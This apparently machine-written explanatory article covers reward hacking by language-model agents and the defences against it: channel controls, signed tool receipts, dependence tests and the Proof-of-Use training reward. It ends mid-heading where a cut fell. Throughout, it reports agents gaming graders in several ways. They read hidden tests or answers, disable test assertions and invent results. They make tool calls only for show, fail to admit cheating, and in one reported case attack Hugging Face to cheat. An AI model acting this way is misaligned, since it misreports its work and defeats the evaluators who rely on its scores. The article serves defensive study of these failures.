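# Channel controls and proof-of-use checks against reward hacking in language-model agents

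## How agents game their rewards and what these controls restrict

A language-model agent is a language model that carries out a task in steps, calling tools such as a search engine, a shell or a code interpreter and reading the results until it submits an answer. Developers set agents large numbers of tasks, either to train them or to measure how good they are. A program usually marks the attempts, since there are too many for people to read. Reward hacking occurs when an agent gets a good mark from that program without doing the task. Developers can defend against it in two ways: by blocking the routes through which an agent could improperly influence its score, and by checking that any tool use or computation the agent claims to have done really happened and affected the result.

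### From task to reward

Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people at AI labs and start-ups for the research institute Epoch AI, describe how agents are trained with reinforcement learning. Each task has a prompt and a grader, and is set in an environment, which consists of the actions open to the agent and the files, programs and simulated applications those actions affect. The agent makes a complete attempt at the task, called a rollout. The grader, which may be a set of unit tests or a second language model with a list of criteria, gives the rollout a numerical score, called the reward. A training algorithm then adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. In a typical coding task, the agent gets a software repository with a bug, and the grader runs the repository's tests to see whether they now pass.

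A benchmark uses the same parts but doesn't update the weights, and the rewards add up to a score that people use to compare models. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes the transcript of an attempt from its outcome. A flight-booking agent may end its transcript by saying that it has booked the flight, but the outcome is whether the airline's database holds a reservation. A grader that reads only the transcript rewards the agent for saying so, whether or not the reservation exists.

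### A grader that counts numbers

In a hypothetical task, a developer wants an agent to look up last year's monthly rainfall at three weather stations, add up the figures for each station, and write the three totals to a report file. Checking the totals would take some work, so the developer writes a grader that gives a reward of 1 if the file contains three numbers and 0 if it doesn't.

That reward is a proxy reward, a measurable score that stands in for what the developer wants, which here is correct totals. Nearly all rewards are proxies. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) gives the everyday examples of user ratings, which stand in for helpful conversation, and passing unit tests, which stands in for working code. Reward hacking means raising the proxy reward without accomplishing the intended task. In the rainfall task, an agent that writes "1, 2, 3" does this and earns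 full reward. The agent need not have intended to deceive anyone. According to NIST, the US standards institute, the validity of a measurement depends on whether a solution violates the evaluator's intent, regardless of the model's own intent.

Training can turn an occasional shortcut into a habit. Suppose the agent attempts the rainfall task in eight rollouts. In four it does the work properly, but in two of those it loses its connection to the weather service and submits nothing. In the other four it makes up three numbers. Six rollouts earn a reward of 1 and two earn 0, so the average is 0.75. GRPO, a widely used training algorithm, compares attempts at the same task and reinforces each one according to how far its reward lies above or below the group's average. Each rewarded rollout counts for +0.25 and each failed one for −0.75. (GRPO usually rescales these values too, which does not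 change their signs.) The values for the four proper attempts sum to 2 × 0.25 − 2 × 0.75 = −1 and those for the four invented reports sum to +1, so on balance the update pushes the model away from looking anything up.

Barber and Denain's interviewees consistently named robustness against reward hacking as the most important quality of a training environment, and one founder said that checking for it takes "many many iterations". Barber and Denain also write that models had become better at avoiding reward hacking over the previous year, but evidence from mid-2026 makes that improvement hard to generalise.

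### What cheating did to one measurement

In June 2026 METR, a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, published its results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR's usual measure is the 50% time horizon. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) describes it as the estimated time a human would need for tasks that the agent has a 50% chance of completing. It does not measure how long the agent can run.

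*Summary of METR's Predeployment Evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol* (METR, 2026) reports a higher rate of detected cheating for this model than for any other public model METR had evaluated with the same agent software. METR counts a score improvement as cheating if it comes from exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task disallows. In one task, the model put exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about a hidden test suite. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The evaluation's result depended almost entirely on how METR treated such runs.

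| Treatment of cheating runs | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | none given |

The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest, for one model on one set of tasks. Counting a cheating run as a failure assumes that the agent could not have done the task honestly, and nobody knows whether that is true. Counting it as a success credits the agent with work it did not do. Discarding cheating runs left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that carry the most information, which is why the interval is so wide. METR does not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. It relied instead on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend to judge that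 the model was not far beyond the state of the art.

METR says that prompts and the exact wording of tasks can affect cheating rates, so the rates don't depend on the model alone. OpenAI had the right to review the post before publication, though METR says it changed no conclusions as a result. Measurement also remains difficult more broadly. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) state in the full title of METR's November capability update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

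AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, found that every model it tested for cheating attempted it, that models did not reliably report it when asked, and that they often gave no sign of it in their written reasoning. Telling an agent not to cheat is easy but seems to have little effect. Rogero reproduces a table from a 2025 METR post in which agents given the plain prompt reward hacked in 80% of cases. The rate was still 80% with "Please do not cheat" added, 70% with "Please do not reward hack", and 95% with a request to use only methods the task's designer likely intended. Those figures concern older models and one set of prompts, but they help explain why developers turn to restricting what an agent can do.

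### Four routes to an unearned reward

A channel is any route by which an agent can learn about, influence or supply what the grader scores. Four channels matter in the rainfall task.

An agent can game its reward by reading the grading script or the answers. If the script is in its working directory, the agent can learn from it that any three numbers will pass. If the developer improves the grader to compare the report with stored totals, the agent can look for the file of totals or a web page that repeats them. Hamin and Edelman, in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, call this solution contamination. In old evaluation logs at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, they found models looking up walkthroughs for cybersecurity challenges on the internet. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of bugs in real software projects, models had consulted newer versions of the code. NIST also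 describes a test in which the evaluation company Scale AI blocked access to Hugging Face, a site that hosts many benchmarks, and performance fell by about 15%.

If the agent has permission to write to the grading script, it can replace the check with one that always passes. It could also alter the rainfall records until they match its report. Hamin and Edelman found models disabling the assertions in SWE-bench Verified tests, the lines that make a test fail when the code is wrong.

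The agent can also make claims without proof. The three numbers in the report are such claims, and so is a sentence like "totals computed from the station records". The grader that counts numbers does not check whether the numbers or the sentence are true.

An agent can also make tool calls just for show. Suppose the developer requires the log to contain three calls to the weather service. The agent could make the three calls, ignore the replies and report invented totals. In *Proof-of-Use*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2025) call this tool-call hacking, where the agent earns reward for well-formed tool calls although its reasoning does not depend on what the tools return.

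Channel controls deal mainly with reading and changing. The developer can remove the answer file, cut the network connection, make the records read-only, or use isolation, which means running the grader or keeping its data where the agent cannot read or alter it. Proof-of-use checks deal with unsupported assertions and calls made for show. The two overlap somewhat, because isolation can also help against unsupported assertions. In hidden recomputation, the grader calculates the rainfall totals itself, from a copy of the records that the agent cannot reach, and compares them with the report. An unsupported assertion then gains the agent nothing unless it happens to be right. This works only where a program can compute the right answer, which excludes much open-ended research.

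A correct answer does not show that the agent looked it up. An agent might produce last year's totals from memory, because the figures were in its training data. The report would be right, but the developer would not learn whether the agent can look up next year's totals.

Both defences can also fail simply because the grader tests for the wrong thing. In an internal set of cybersecurity tasks that Hamin and Edelman examined, models crashed the target server with a flood of traffic instead of exploiting the intended vulnerability, and the grader accepted it. This happened in at least 4.8% of logs, compared with 0.1% to 0.3% for the other kinds of cheating in their table. Hiding the grader would not have fixed its criterion. Likewise, in the rainfall task, "1, 2, 3" earns full reward even if the grading script sits on a separate machine.

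"Channel control", or "proxy-channel control", is a descriptive label for these restrictions and has no settled definition in the literature. "Proof-of-use check" is also a general description, but capitalized "Proof-of-Use" is the name of the training method that Ma and colleagues propose.

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian et al., 2026) sorts reward hacks by what they exploit: surface features of the output, the reasoning, the grader, or the environment. In the rainfall task, examples might be, respectively, an impressively long report, a fabricated calculation, a phrase that sways a language model acting as judge, and a rewritten test script. Channel controls mostly address the environment and access to the grader, while proof-of-use checks mostly address the reasoning. Neither does much to stop hacks that exploit surface features, since an agent can use its tools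 genuinely and still pad its report.

Closing one channel may also lead an agent to use another. Rogero describes agents that could not find leaked answers on the web and turned to the benchmark's source code instead. In the most serious case, OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face and several other victims in July 2026, apparently to cheat on tests they were taking. A developer who closes a channel therefore has to measure reward hacking again, in other channels as well as the closed one.

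### Did the call happen, and did it matter?

When an agent claims to have used a tool, a proof-of-use check can test whether the call happened, whether the agent received the tool's real output, and whether the result depended on that output. An agent can pass one of these tests and fail the next.

The easiest thing to check is whether a tool call happened, provided that the evidence does not come from the agent. *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026) describes a design in which the model only requests a call. The runtime, the ordinary program around the model, carries out the call and writes a receipt with the tool's name, the time, and hashes of the input and output. (A hash is a short fingerprint of data that changes if the data change.) The runtime signs the receipt with a secret key that the model cannot access, so the model cannot forge a receipt for a call that never took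 place.

A real call does not guarantee that the agent worked from real output. The weather service may return an error page, and the agent may then fill in the readings itself. Or a script the agent wrote may replace the real readings with invented ones before the output reaches the transcript. If the receipt covers the service's own reply, a grader can use the hash of the output to detect the substitution.

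A genuine record can still be attached to the wrong claim. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Actions with Receipts*, point out that a citation and an execution log can each be valid but come from a different run or a different version of the source. For example, an agent might support a claim about one station with a genuine receipt for another. Their remedy links the claim, the source passage and the execution through seven separately testable properties. When they removed a property, the remaining checks detected only 1.6% to 6.3% of the attacks aimed at it.

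Dependence is harder to verify, because an agent can call the weather service, receive the true readings, write down numbers it would have written anyway, and still have valid receipts. The usual test is to alter the tool's output and see whether the answer changes. *CodeV* (2025) applies this test to agents that use image tools to answer questions about pictures, by masking the returned images, replacing them with noise, or removing them. The comparison agents changed their final answers about 1% to 5% of the time. The CodeV agent, whose training rewards took its tool use into account, changed its answers 8% to 10% of the time.

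Even for CodeV, around nine answers in ten stayed the same when the tool's image was spoiled, which supports a weaker claim than the researchers' conclusion that CodeV relies on its tools. Some of the unchanged answers may have come from agents that ignored their tools, and others from agents that had a second way to reach the answer. The researchers did observe CodeV switching to text-only reasoning when the image was spoiled. An unchanged answer is therefore weak evidence that a tool call was for show. A changed answer is also ambiguous, because noise can mislead an agent that had not made good use of the original image.

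The checks also differ in how much effort they take. A receipt takes a few hashes and a signature for each call. A test of dependence requires rerunning at least part of the model's work on altered output, and someone has to decide beforehand which alterations should change the answer.

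## Proof-of-Use: rewarding a research agent for relying on what it retrieves

A deep research agent answers a question by searching multiple sources over several steps, reading the results and deciding what to look up next. Developers usually train such agents on questions with known answers, using a reward with two parts. The format score measures whether the agent's tool calls and final answer follow the required layout, and the correctness score measures how well the final answer matches the known one.

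reward = a × format score + b × correctness score

The developer chooses the weights a and b. *A Comprehensive Survey on Reinforcement Learning-based Agentic Search* (2025) reports that Search-R1, a search agent that many later papers use as a baseline, scores correctness by exact match with the known answer. Ma and colleagues published Proof-of-Use (PoU) in October 2025. It replaces the weighted sum with a reward that also depends on whether the agent relied on what it retrieved.

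### Why the usual reward pays for ignored searches

Suppose an agent is asked which of two film directors was born first, and it remembers the answer from its training data. In one rollout, it searches for each director, reads the two birth dates and compares them. In another, it runs the same two searches, ignores the results and answers from memory. Both rollouts have a valid format and a correct answer, and the reward doesn't depend on the contents of the search results, so both earn the same reward however its terms are weighted.

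Models know enough for this to matter. *Search-G1* (Cheng, Ma and colleagues, 2026) measured how well Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the model that Ma and colleagues also train, answers questions without searching. The model got 20.3% right on HotpotQA and 25.0% on 2WikiMultiHopQA, two collections of questions that typically require facts from more than one Wikipedia article. Ma and colleagues take all their training questions from these two collections, so the model could search, ignore the results and still collect the full reward on about a fifth to a quarter of them. This is a rough estimate, since the model may remember more or less about the training questions than about the ones used in *Search-G1*.

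GRPO, the training algorithm from the rainfall example, cannot correct this by itself. With the rescaling that the example left out, the value it gives each rollout, called the advantage, is

advantage = (reward − group mean) / (group standard deviation + δ)

Here δ is a small constant that keeps the division stable. If every rollout in the group is correct, all the rewards are equal and every advantage is zero, so the model learns nothing about how to search. If some rollouts are wrong, the correct ones all get the same positive advantage, including those in which the model ignored its search results.

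Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Information Policy Optimization for Search Agents*, describe the resulting behaviour as prior-driven reasoning, in which an agent settles on an answer from memory and searches mainly to confirm it. When they trained a 7-billion-parameter agent on final answers alone, its rate of using evidence that supported the answer was 21.9%. Adding a reward for evidence use raised the rate to 60.7%. They also found that prior-driven reasoning increased during training with IGPO, a method that rewards each step for bringing the model closer to the correct answer. So more frequent feedback does not solve the problem if all of it concerns the answer. A language model helped to classify the reasoning in that comparison, so the rates depend partly on its classifications.

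### Tool-call hacking and its two signs

Ma and colleagues describe two signs of tool-call hacking, in which an agent earns reward for calls whose output it ignores.

One is a collapse onto a few tools. If calls to one tool happen to precede rewarded answers early in training, the algorithm reinforces those calls, and the agent gradually stops using tools that might have served it better. Nothing in the usual reward corrects this at individual steps. In one agent that Ma and colleagues trained with the usual reward and a larger set of tools, web searches came to make up 94.6% of all calls, and the browser that opens search results made up 3.2%. This suggests a collapse, although an agent could also favor one tool because it really is the most useful.

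The other sign, which is closer to the definition, is reasoning that stays the same when the tool output changes. Ma and colleagues demonstrate it by replacing the text of a tool's response with the single word "content" and leaving the surrounding structure intact. DeepResearcher, an agent trained on format and correctness, carried on as if it had found the information it needed. The PoU agent marked the response as unhelpful and switched to another tool. Ma and colleagues report seeing this pattern consistently, but they print only one step for each agent.

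Proof-of-Use applies only to retrieval tools because the effects of other tools are easier to observe. When an agent writes a program and runs it, the output or error message shows what the program did, and the answer often comes straight from that output. A search only adds text to what the model can read. Someone reading the transcript cannot tell whether the agent's next sentence came from that text or from memory, and a reward based on format and correctness doesn't depend on which it was. An agent can also run a calculation and ignore the result, but ignored output is hardest to notice in retrieval.

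### Putting the use of evidence on record

PoU requires the agent to make a claim about the evidence at each step, which a program can then test. The agent's tools are web search, a browser, search of a local document collection, and search of a knowledge graph (a database of facts about things and how they are related). A proxy program between the agent and each tool returns the evidence as paragraph-sized snippets, each with a stable ID.

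After every tool response, the agent must state whether the response was helpful, "yes" or "no", and list the IDs of the snippets it is relying on. If it answers "no", it enters a null value instead of IDs. It then reasons about what to do next and either calls another tool or gives its final answer. In the film example, the agent might receive five snippets about the first director, answer "yes", cite snippet 2, note the birth date and search for the second director.

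An untrained model would rarely follow this protocol, so Ma and colleagues begin with ordinary fine-tuning on examples. They had GPT-5 generate multi-step solutions with simulated tool responses, then rewrote the solutions in the PoU format. They kept an example only if every step passed the format and citation checks and the solution had between 3 and 10 steps. These criteria cover only form and length, so an example could meet them even if its reasoning did not depend on the snippets it cited. The model must therefore learn to rely on evidence during the reinforcement learning that follows.

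### The citation reward

The citation reward checks the record at each step. A step scores +1 if it meets three conditions, and −1 if it fails any of them:

- the verdict and the citation are in the correct syntax;
- they are consistent, so that "yes" comes with at least one ID and "no" comes with none;
- every cited ID appears in the list that the proxy returned.

The citation reward for the rollout is the average of these scores. With T steps in total, the average runs over steps 2 to T, because the agent has no tool response to judge at step 1:

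citation reward = (sum of step scores from 2 to T) / (T − 1)

An agent with four such steps, three valid and one citing a nonexistent ID, gets a citation reward of (3 − 1)/4 = 0.5. If the agent answers immediately without calling a tool, T is 1 and the citation reward is 0. An honest "no" gets the same reward as a "yes", so this reward gives the agent no reason to claim that a useless search helped.

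These conditions catch invented sources and contradictory records, and a program can check them with little compute. But an agent that ignores every response can satisfy them all by writing "yes" and copying any ID from the list.

### The evidence-sensitivity reward

To find out whether the verdict depends on the evidence, PoU changes the evidence. Before choosing "yes" or "no", the model assigns a probability to each. Let q be the probability of "yes" given the real tool response, and q′ the probability of "yes" after the trainer has altered that response. The reward for the step is

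sensitivity reward = s × (q′ − q)

where the sign s depends on the agent's original verdict.

If the agent said "yes", the trainer replaces the cited snippets with text on an unrelated topic, and s is −1. Suppose the probability of "yes" falls from q = 0.95 to q′ = 0.40 once snippet 2 no longer mentions the director. The reward is −1 × (0.40 − 0.95) = 0.55. If the agent would have said "yes" whatever the snippets contained, q′ stays at 0.95 and the reward is 0. If the probability of "yes" rises when the evidence gets worse, the reward is negative.

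If the agent said "no", the trainer picks one of the returned documents at random and replaces its contents with a lure, a passage that a language model has written to look relevant to the query. Here s is +1, so if the lure raises q from 0.10 to 0.70, the agent earns 0.60. Without the lure, an agent could avoid the test by always saying "no", which would also give it a perfect citation reward. The lure need not be true, so this half of the test rewards the agent for responding to apparent relevance, not accuracy.

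The trainer doesn't alter every step. For each rollout it randomly selects B steps from those with valid citations, where

B = min(T − 1, B_max, number of steps with valid citations)

and then averages the results. In the main experiments B_max is 1, so the trainer tests at most one step per rollout. It also stores the model's earlier computations and reruns only the end of the text, which costs much less than producing a new rollout.

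The choice of replacement text can affect a comparison like this. *IG-Search* (2026) describes a different reward that also compares the model's behaviour with real and substituted evidence. The trained agent reached an average accuracy of 0.430 when the substitutes were randomly chosen documents. It reached 0.414 with the least relevant results for the same query, because those results still overlapped with the topic. Removing the evidence altogether gave 0.403. The paper's explanation is that an emptied context is also shorter, which biases the comparison. PoU uses ordinary unrelated text, which is close to the option that worked best, although the differences are modest and come from another method.

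More fundamentally, the methods differ in where they look for dependence. PoU measures the probability of a one-word verdict. Guo and colleagues measure how likely the model was to write the agent's next reasoning and search query, with and without attention to the retrieved passages. The reward is the difference between the two log-likelihoods, averaged over the length of the text. Cheng and colleagues delete the retrieved text and check whether the final answer changes. Of the three, the verdict is the furthest from what a user cares about. An agent could in principle give verdicts that respond to the evidence and then go on reasoning from memory.

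Sensitivity is also not enough as a training goal. When Guo and colleagues rewarded only the effect of evidence on the next action, the 7-billion-parameter agent's use of irrelevant evidence was 28.9%, compared with 11.3% for the agent trained on answers alone. Rewarding both the effect of evidence and the final answer brought it down to 9.1%. An agent rewarded only for sensitivity can learn to react to whatever it retrieves. In PoU, it learns which evidence is worth reacting to from the reward for the final answer.

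### From supported answers to correct ones

PoU gives the final answer two scores, each between 0 and 1. The answer-support score measures whether the evidence the agent cited supports the answer. A separate language model, GPT-4o-mini, assigns it using the Faithfulness measure from the evaluation toolkit Ragas. This score is 0 if the agent called no tool or had no step with a valid citation. For the correctness score, a language model compares the answer with the known answer.

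Ma and colleagues use both because correctness provides little guidance early in training. When the model gets most questions wrong, few rollouts earn anything for correctness, and a lucky guess earns as much as careful research. The support score gives the agent partial credit for an answer that follows from its sources. As the model improves, PoU shifts the weight towards correctness:

answer reward = α × support + (1 − α) × correctness

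The mixing weight α depends on how well the model has been doing recently. After each batch of rollouts, the trainer calculates the batch's average correctness ĉ and updates a running average c̄:

new c̄ = β × old c̄ + (1 − β) × ĉ

A β close to 1 makes the running average change slowly. The weight is then a logistic function of the distance between c̄ and a threshold τ:

α = 1 / (1 + e^(−κ(τ − c̄)))

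When c̄ equals the threshold τ, α is 0.5 and the two scores count equally. Support counts for more when c̄ is below τ, and correctness counts for more when it is above. κ sets how abruptly the weighting changes. Ma and colleagues do not report their values for κ, τ or β. With invented values of κ = 10 and τ = 0.5, α is 0.731 at a running average of 0.4 and 0.047 at 0.8. All rollouts in a batch share the same α, so once the model does well overall, correctness dominates even on questions it still often gets wrong.

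The final reward is the plain average of the three terms:

final reward = (citation reward + sensitivity reward + answer reward) / 3

If the rollout violates the basic format for reasoning, tool calls or the answer, the final reward is −1 regardless of everything else.

### A worked example

The values in this example are invented. Two rollouts answer the question about the directors correctly, and both have perfect citation records. In the grounded rollout, the agent used what it read. Its sensitivity is 0.55, as calculated above, and the judge gives its answer a support score of 0.8. In the decorative rollout, the agent copied IDs regardless of what the snippets contained. Its sensitivity is 0 and its support score is 0.2.

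Early in training, with α = 0.731, the grounded rollout has an answer reward of 0.731 × 0.8 + 0.269 × 1 = 0.854 and a final reward of (1 + 0.55 + 0.854)/3, or about 0.80. The decorative rollout has an answer reward of 0.731 × 0.2 + 0.269 × 1 = 0.415 and a final reward of (1 + 0 + 0.415)/3, or about 0.47. Both rollouts would have received the same score under the usual reward.

The table repeats the calculation for late in training, with α = 0.047, and adds two other rollouts. In one, the agent relied on its sources but they led it to a wrong answer, perhaps because a page gave the wrong birth date. In the other, the agent answered correctly from memory without searching. Its sensitivity counts as 0 here because there was no tool response to alter.

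| Rollout | Citation | Sensitivity | Support | Correctness | Final reward, early | Final reward, late |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grounded, correct | 1 | 0.55 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| Decorative, correct | 1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| Grounded, wrong | 1 | 0.55 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.71 | 0.53 |
| No search, correct | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.09 | 0.32 |

The gap between the grounded and decorative rollouts shrinks from 0.33 early in training to 0.19 late in training. Sensitivity contributes 0.55/3 = 0.183 both early and late, but the contribution from the difference in support falls from 0.731 × 0.6/3 = 0.146 to 0.047 × 0.6/3 = 0.009. Sensitivity then accounts for about 95% of the gap. Since the trainer tests at most one step per rollout, nearly all the remaining pressure against decorative searching comes from a single altered response.

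The same would be true from the beginning if the decorative agent chose its citations better. The judge compares the answer with the cited text, so it cannot detect whether the agent used that text. An agent that answers from memory and cites a snippet that happens to agree could also get a support score of 0.8, and only the sensitivity term would count against it.

Early in training, the rollout with the wrong answer earns more than the decorative rollout with the correct answer, 0.71 compared with 0.47, and late in training it earns less. With these values, the order reverses when the mixing weight α falls below about 0.28. PoU can therefore reinforce wrong answers early in training if the agent reached them by relying on the evidence it retrieved. Cheng and colleagues rule this out in their own reward, which always ranks a correct answer above a wrong one and uses reliance on evidence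 only to distinguish between correct answers.

Their reward also differs from PoU's in giving extra credit to a correct answer without a search when the model seems to know the answer already. Under PoU, the same behaviour earns 0.09 early and 0.32 late, less than the decorative rollout at both points. An agent that knows the answer therefore does better under PoU by searching for show than by not searching, although it does best by searching and using the results. Other methods reward the search call more directly. *SIGHT* (2026), for example, adds a bonus of 0.1 if the agent searches and its answer is at least partly right.

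### What GRPO does with the rewards

Ma and colleagues feed the final reward into GRPO, with eight rollouts per group, so its effect depends on what else is in the group. Suppose that three rollouts are grounded and correct, three are decorative and correct, and two are decorative and wrong. The wrong ones have the same citation, sensitivity and support values as the other decorative rollouts, which gives them a final reward of 0.38 early and 0.34 late. The formula for the advantage then gives these results:

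| Rollout | Usual reward | PoU, early | PoU, late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grounded, correct | +0.54 | +1.19 | +0.95 |
| Decorative, correct | +0.54 | −0.53 | +0.03 |
| Decorative, wrong | −1.62 | −0.99 | −1.47 |

The usual reward reinforces decorative searching exactly as much as real research. PoU discourages decorative searching early in training, even when the answer is right. Late in training, it has almost no effect on decorative rollouts with correct answers, because their rewards are then close to the group's average.

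The late result depends on some rollouts being wrong. If all eight were correct, four grounded and four decorative, the advantages would be about +0.94 and −0.94 both early and late, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the effect of the shrinking gap. PoU can therefore keep discouraging decorative searches until the end of training on questions the model reliably gets right, but this effect fades on questions it still sometimes gets wrong.

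## What the Proof-of-Use experiments establish

Ma and colleagues found that, in nearly every comparison, an agent trained with PoU answered more questions correctly than agents trained with the usual reward. They did not count how often each agent ignored its search results, so the experiments are better evidence about accuracy than about tool-call hacking.

### The main comparison

Ma and colleagues tested on 3,197 questions. They drew 512 from each of six collections, including their two training collections, HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA, and added all 125 from a small collection called Bamboogle.

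The most informative baseline is DeepResearcher+, which Ma and colleagues made by retraining DeepResearcher from scratch with the usual reward but the same tools as the PoU agent. They scored every answer with F1, which measures how much its words overlap with those of the known answer, and with a judge score, which is a language model's assessment of whether the answer is right.

| Question set | Judge: PoU | Judge: DeepResearcher+ | F1: PoU | F1: DeepResearcher+ | Highest F1 of any agent |
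|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 67.2 | 61.7 | 54.9 | 50.3 | 55.9 (Search-R1) |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 78.0 | 67.4 | 68.3 | 61.2 | 68.3 (PoU) |
| Natural Questions | 67.2 | 58.7 | 45.5 | 37.9 | 45.5 (PoU) |
| TriviaQA | 89.6 | 82.1 | 77.6 | 76.0 | 78.4 (DeepResearcher) |
| MuSiQue | 34.1 | 26.5 | 29.0 | 23.0 | 29.0 (PoU) |
| Bamboogle | 74.6 | 70.4 | 69.5 | 68.9 | 71.0 (DeepResearcher) |
| PopQA | 61.2 | 54.5 | 55.7 | 51.1 | 55.7 (PoU) |

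PoU beats DeepResearcher+ on both F1 and judge score for all seven datasets, and it has the highest judge score of any agent on each. Its F1 score is the second highest on HotpotQA, TriviaQA and Bamboogle.

The table gives one score per agent and set, with no error bars. With 512 questions, the margin of error on the difference between two agents is about 6 points if their scores are independent, and somewhat smaller if they tend to get the same questions right. The 10.6-point lead on 2WikiMultiHopQA is well outside that margin, but the 5.5-point lead on HotpotQA is not. On Bamboogle, 4.2 points is about five questions. Seven leads in the same direction are unlikely to be due to chance in which questions were chosen, but a second training run could still have turned out differently.

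DeepResearcher+ is also a somewhat weak baseline. The extra tools lowered its judge score on five of the seven sets compared with the original DeepResearcher. On average, PoU leads DeepResearcher+ by 7.2 points and the original by 5.6, though the original had the advantage of training on Natural Questions and TriviaQA.

### The judge and the head start

PoU's lead over DeepResearcher+ is larger on the judge score than on F1 for every question set. The lead averages 7.2 points on the judge score and 4.6 on F1, and on TriviaQA it is 7.5 and 1.6. One possible reason is that the PoU agent learned to phrase answers in ways its judge accepts. GPT-4o-mini is the only judge model Ma and colleagues name, so it probably both rewarded the agent during training and marked its answers in the test. The difference may also be harmless, since a correct answer in a full sentence loses F1 for its extra words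 but satisfies a judge. The results don't distinguish between these explanations. But PoU also leads on F1, so a lenient judge can't account for the whole advantage.

PoU also had the advantage of first learning to imitate GPT-5's solutions, a stage Ma and colleagues do not describe for DeepResearcher+. They partly address this by testing PoU-SFT, an agent that stops after the imitation stage. It scores below DeepResearcher+ on all seven sets, with 45.5 on HotpotQA, 41.9 on 2WikiMultiHopQA and 35.2 on Bamboogle, so imitation alone does not produce PoU's lead.

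It may still have given reinforcement learning a better starting point. Testing this would require training PoU-SFT further with the usual reward. Without that comparison, it's hard to say how much of PoU's advantage comes from its reward.

### Unfamiliar tools, ablations and tool entropy

Ma and colleagues also tested the agents on two sets of biomedical questions, BioASQ and PQArefEval, with a biomedical literature search tool that the agents had not used in training. PoU scored 45.6 and 48.7, compared with 37.1 and 42.4 for DeepResearcher+. When they added an irrelevant tool, PoU's scores fell to 43.9 and 48.3, while the original DeepResearcher's fell from 38.9 to 31.8 on BioASQ and from 42.1 to 37.6 on PQArefEval.

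This suggests that PoU agents are harder to distract, but the comparison is not well matched. The original DeepResearcher trained with only two tools, and Ma and colleagues report no result for DeepResearcher+ with the irrelevant tool. Training with more tools might by itself teach an agent to ignore a useless one.

In the ablations, the researchers changed or removed parts of the reward and measured performance during training. Testing two steps per rollout for sensitivity instead of one made training more stable and improved the final result. Replacing the shifting mix of support and correctness with a fixed one slowed early progress and lowered final performance. Without the answer-support score, training became unstable and often collapsed. The figure caption also lists a run without the sensitivity reward, but Ma and colleagues do not discuss it. That result would have been useful because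 the sensitivity reward is the only part of the reward that tests dependence by changing the evidence. More sensitivity testing would probably not slow training much, since Guo and colleagues calculate their evidence reward after every retrieval, and this lengthened each training step by 4.6% for a 7-billion-parameter model.

To measure whether agents collapse onto a few tools, Ma and colleagues use normalized entropy:

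entropy = −(sum over tools of p × log p) / log K

Here p is a tool's share of all calls and K is the number of tools. The entropy is 0 if every call goes to one tool and 1 if the calls are evenly spread. For DeepResearcher+, which made 94.6% of its calls to web search, it would be about 0.22 if all calls outside web search and the browser went to a single third tool. During training, DeepResearcher's entropy declined, while PoU's varied a lot at first and then settled at an intermediate value. In the tests, the PoU agent changed its mix of tools from task to task.

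Entropy depends only on which tools the agent calls, so this result doesn't establish that the agent chooses its tools for a reason, though it is what one would hope to see if it did. An agent can have an entropy of 1 by spreading its calls evenly while ignoring every result, and one that carefully uses the results of a single search engine has an entropy of 0.

### Counting ignored evidence

A direct test would change what the tools return and measure how often the final answer stays the same, before and after PoU training. Ma and colleagues do not report this rate. They could have measured it by running their demonstration with the word "content" on the whole test set.

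Chen, Zhang and Cai (2026), in *MedAgent-R1*, report rates of this kind for an agent that searches clinical guidelines, drug information and research abstracts to answer medical questions. Their experiment also includes the comparison missing from the PoU study. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on example solutions and then continued training it in two ways. One version earned its reward for correct answers alone. The other got credit for a correct answer only if every claim in its summary of the evidence followed from a source it cited for that claim. (It also earned smaller rewards for supported claims and relevant searches, and paid a small penalty for each search.)

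| Training | Accuracy | Claims with no citation or an unsupportive one | Accuracy lost with irrelevant evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 69.6% | 16.5% | 8 points |
| Then reward for correct answers | 74.6% | 31.8% | 5 points |
| Then reward conditional on evidence | 75.1% | 4.7% | 17 points |

For the last column, Chen and colleagues replaced the retrieved passages with passages retrieved for other questions. Training on correct answers nearly doubled the share of unsupported claims. It also made the agent depend less on its evidence, since the agent lost less accuracy when the passages were useless. The conditional reward reversed both changes. The two reinforcement-learning versions differ by only about half a point in accuracy, so accuracy in this experiment was almost useless for judging whether the agent used its sources. That is a good reason not to treat PoU's higher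 accuracy as a measure of reduced hacking.

Chen and colleagues also used separate models for training and evaluation. The reward came from a small model that checks whether one text follows from another, while GPT-5.5 measured the unsupported claims. Physicians agreed with GPT-5.5 on 91.3% of 300 sampled claims.

Other work has also found the problem PoU addresses. *Beyond Correctness* (2025), published the same month as PoU, reports that search agents trained only on outcomes often reason unfaithfully even when their answers are correct. When Guo and colleagues classified the reasoning behind correct answers, 59.4% of the answers were evidence-driven for an agent trained with IGPO's reward for progress, and 70.2% for an agent trained with their own evidence reward. Even with the evidence reward, about three in ten correct answers came mainly from memory.

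These results make it more plausible that PoU reduces tool-call hacking, but they come from experiments with other rewards, and neither Guo and colleagues nor Chen and colleagues cite PoU. No independent replication of PoU appears to have been published as of October 2026.

### A verdict can change while the answer stays the same

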